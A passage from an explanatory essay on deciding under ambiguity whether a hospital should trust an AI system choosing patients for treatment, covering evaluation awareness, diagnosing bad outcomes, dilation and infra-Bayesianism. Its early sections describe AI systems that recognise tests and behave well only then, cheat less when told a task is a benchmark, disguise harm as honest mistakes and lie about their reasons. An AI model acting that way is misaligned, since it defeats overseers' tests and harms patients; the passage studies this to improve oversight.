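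Clues that appear only in real use are much more damaging. Kovařík and colleagues describe a misaligned system that behaves well until it sees something that could not occur in a test. If such clues are common enough in real use, waiting for one can be the system's best strategy, and testers then learn nothing from extra tests. The date format that identified real patient files in the earlier example would be enough to make this possible. When the hospital reviews its tests, it should therefore look first for features of real files that are missing from test files.

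The screening result also assumes that the hospital can simulate the task, judge every test result correctly, and ensure that the system cares only about what happens in real use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simulation and judgement may both be difficult for valuable long-term work. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, a misaligned system can do harm that looks like an honest mistake. It then always prefers such harm to good behaviour, and the tests never expose it.

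Chen and colleagues also leave out retraining. A developer who retrains a failed system until it passes may have taught it to recognise the tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this possibility about work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Training against scheming reduced the models' covert behaviour but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests. The hospital should keep some tests that the developer never uses in training.

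### How often current models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 AI models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored highest in their family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

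These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Anthropic found such remarks in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one evaluation. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the rate for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting these remarks misses some cases. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rate of awareness as significant and says the model does not always put that awareness into words.

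Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, but not always. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but also one in which adding or removing remarks about testing had little effect on models' answers. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single artificial task.

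An effect of that size would matter a great deal to the hospital. A system that cheats on 34% of tasks has a 1.6% chance of passing ten tests, so ten passes would raise α from 0.8 to above 0.99. If it cheats on only 7% of tasks when it detects that it is being tested, it has a 48% chance of passing all ten, and α should rise only to 0.89.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study in which two OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' output identified the situation as a test in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones. The models succeeded 61% of the time when they identified the test's purpose correctly, but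 23% when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but the result is a good reason not to treat every failed test as evidence of a bad objective.

The models also sometimes mistook real work for a test, which is mildly encouraging because screening depends on the system being unsure whether its work is real. The study doesn't show how often they were certain that real work was real.

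When nobody knows how a model's awareness of being tested affects its pass rate, the sensible response is to leave α unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

The hospital has an advantage over a laboratory because it receives real patient files every day. It can send them to the system, record the list the system produces and let doctors decide whom to treat. The system then sees the same files as in real use, though other cues may reveal that it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can detect inconsistent replies from simulated software even when the conversations are real.

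However, the hospital learns results only for patients whom doctors treat anyway, so it may know a list's success rate only within a wide range, as with the base rate.

### Finding the cause of a bad outcome

Suppose the hospital has let the system choose 90 patients, and 70 of them have come to harm. The system could be the misinformed one from the first example, which had the right objective but outside data, or the billing system, whose objective was for treatments to fail. Three comparisons can help the hospital tell them apart.

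| Comparison | Result if the data misled the system | Result if the system wants billable failures | What could mislead the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's system, trained on the same records, chooses from the same patients | It makes the same mistake | It chooses other patients | Both systems have the same wrong objective |
| The same system chooses patients at the hospital where it was trained | Most of them benefit | Most of them come to harm | The system recognises the test, or its wrong goal shows only in new surroundings |
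| The hospital looks at the direction of the errors | Errors don't follow revenue | Errors favour patients who bring in revenue | Revenue is linked to something medical, or the system hides the pattern |

To examine the direction of the errors, the hospital needs a feature that affects the suspected objective but not treatment success. Suppose half of the 450 carriers of the blood marker have insurance that pays for follow-up care, and this insurance doesn't affect whether the treatment works. The misinformed system ignores insurance, so about 45 of its 90 patients will have it. The chance that 60 or more will have it is below 1 in 1,000. If the hospital finds 60, it should check whether insured patients differ in some other way that the system could have used. If they don't, it should suspect the objective. If the hospital finds 45, the system could still be seeking revenue but giving up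 some of it to avoid suspicion.

How far α should fall depends on what the hospital knows about its data. Suppose a misaligned system would produce a list this bad half the time, and an aligned system with sound data only 5% of the time. The bad list then lowers α from 0.8 to 0.29. But if the inputs mean something different at this hospital, an aligned system might also produce such a list half the time, and α should stay at 0.8. Until the hospital knows whether its data are sound, α could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.8. That range includes the 0.56 threshold, so checking the data could settle whether to keep using the system.

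Choices alone can't separate a wrong belief from a wrong objective. Suppose the system thinks the treatment works for a share s of carriers and gives a score of 1 to each success and f to each failure. It wants to treat carriers if

s + (1 − s)f > 0.

With the hospital's score of f = −1, this means s is above 1/2. A system using the true rate, 2/9, will choose the same patients if f is above −2/7, meaning that a failure subtracts less than 2/7 of a point. Both explanations fit the list. To distinguish them, the hospital has to change what the system believes, as it did in the first example with its own outcome records, and it has to know that the system has used the records. Asking the system why it chose these patients won't establish which explanation is right, because a misaligned system can lie.

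Even without diagnosing the fault, the hospital can look for a response that works in both cases. If it bars the system from treating carriers, the 90 places go to non-carriers, two thirds of whom benefit. The payoff is +30 with either system, as long as the inputs don't distinguish one non-carrier from another. If they do, the billing system could still find 90 non-carriers whom treatment would harm, so the hospital should keep the limit on numbers.

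### When new information widens the range

The hospital also has to revise its ambiguity set. The usual method is to apply Bayes's rule separately to each distribution in it. This can leave the hospital less certain than before, whatever it learns.

Suppose a treatment would help 60 of 100 patients and harm the other 40, so treating all of them yields a net benefit of 20. A system puts each patient on a yes list if it predicts a benefit and on a no list if it doesn't. It correctly classifies a share a of the patients who would benefit and the same share of those who would be harmed. The hospital knows only that a lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The yes list contains 60a patients who would benefit and 40(1 − a) who would be harmed, so treating them yields 100a − 40. Treating the patients on the no list yields 60 − 100a.

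| Policy | Payoff if a = 0.3 | Payoff if a = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the yes list | −10 | +30 | −10 |
| Treat the no list | +30 | −10 | −10 |
| Treat both | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Treat neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the lists arrive, every patient has a 60% chance of benefiting. Afterward, the chance could be anything from 39% (18 of 46) to 78% (42 of 54), whichever list the patient is on. The hospital knows before it sees either list that its exact figure will become a wide range. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

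Dilation can also cause the hospital to abandon a good plan. The best maxmin plan is to treat everyone, which guarantees +20. But if the hospital updates each distribution and then considers one list at a time, it finds that treating either list has a worst case of −10, so it treats nobody and gets 0. It would be better off without the lists, like the principal who would pay to avoid hearing about the urn. The hospital goes wrong by judging the yes list using a = 0.3 and the no list using a = 0.7, when a can't have both values.

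### Two ways to keep to the plan

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider addressed this problem in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) by requiring the ambiguity set to be rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the ranges the principal might face later. A maxmin principal with such a set never wants to change the plan after updating. In the example, the hospital would have to add the possibility that both lists have a success rate of 39%. Treating everyone could then lose about 22 points, so the hospital would plan from the start to treat no one. This plan is consistent, but it gives up a guaranteed gain of 20 points to guard against a case the hospital knows is impossible.

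Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel offer a different answer in infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They designed it for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. As in maxmin, the agent judges a policy by its worst case over a set. But each member of the set pairs a constant with a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that it need not add up to 1. When the agent learns that an event has occurred, it restricts each measure to that event and adds to the constant whatever the policy would have yielded if the event had not occurred.

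For the yes list, the hospital therefore adds the planned payoff from the no list, 60 − 100a. Treating the yes list gives

(100a − 40) + (60 − 100a) = 20

whatever a is. Leaving it untreated gives 60 − 100a, which could be −10. The hospital treats the yes list, and the same reasoning leads it to treat the no list, so it keeps to its plan and gets +20.

This works without adding impossible cases, but the agent must track payoffs from events that it knows did not occur. That is routine when there are two real lists, but with a single patient on the yes list, it means basing the treatment partly on what would have happened if the patient had been on the no list. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who insist that only facts should change a person's beliefs, would probably object. As with the urn, a hospital can often get the same result by following a protocol written in advance. Infra-Bayesianism is more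 useful to an agent that faces too many situations to write a protocol for each.

Outcomes can narrow the range again, but updating each distribution separately removes only those that make the data impossible. In *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007), Epstein and Schneider propose dropping any distribution that makes the data much less likely than the best-fitting one does. Suppose the hospital drops those that make the data less than 1/20 as likely. The yes list is worth treating by itself if a is above 0.4. If 8 of the first 10 patients treated from yes lists benefit, a = 0.4 still makes the data about 1/7 as likely as the best fit does, so it stays in the set. If 16 of the first 20 benefit, the ratio is about 1/46, and the hospital can drop 0.4 and every lower value.

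### Signs of a bad robust policy

A hospital that treats neither list never collects those 20 results, so its range does not narrow. This is one reason to be suspicious of a robust policy that always selects the default. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a principal who puts all the weight on the worst case selects the default in every group, whatever the base rates are. The hospital should ask what evidence would lead it to use the system. If it can't name any, its rule or its ambiguity set already determines the decision. It could then treat a few patients on the system's advice to collect results.

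Selecting the default is sometimes the correct choice. The principal in Dworczak and Smolin's model is right to ignore an adviser with a low α, but starts to use the advice once α is high enough, so evidence still matters.

Another bad sign is a policy that flips when the set changes slightly, as the all-or-nothing rule for two actions can. For the 900 younger patients and a fully informed system, the guaranteed payoff from complete trust is 400α − 500(1 − α), which is −5 at α = 0.55 and +4 at α = 0.56. At 0.55 the hospital treats no one, but at 0.56 it lets the system decide for all 900 patients and could lose 500 points. Few hospitals can estimate α to within 0.01. The hospital should calculate its policy for several plausible sets and, if the answer flips, start with a small number of places.

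The most serious problem arises when the default is itself unsafe. The earlier calculations treat the default payoff as certain, but it depends on a base rate that can change. For the 900 patients aged 40 to 75, treating everyone yields +360 when the treatment works for 70% of them. If a new strain of the disease reduces that to 40%, treating everyone loses 180. The earlier safeguard of at least 840 treatments makes this worse, because only 360 patients would benefit and even a perfectly informed, aligned system would have to harm 480. The hospital should include the default in its worst-case calculations, keep checking the base rate, and suspend the minimum if recent results suggest that the success rate has fallen below 50%.
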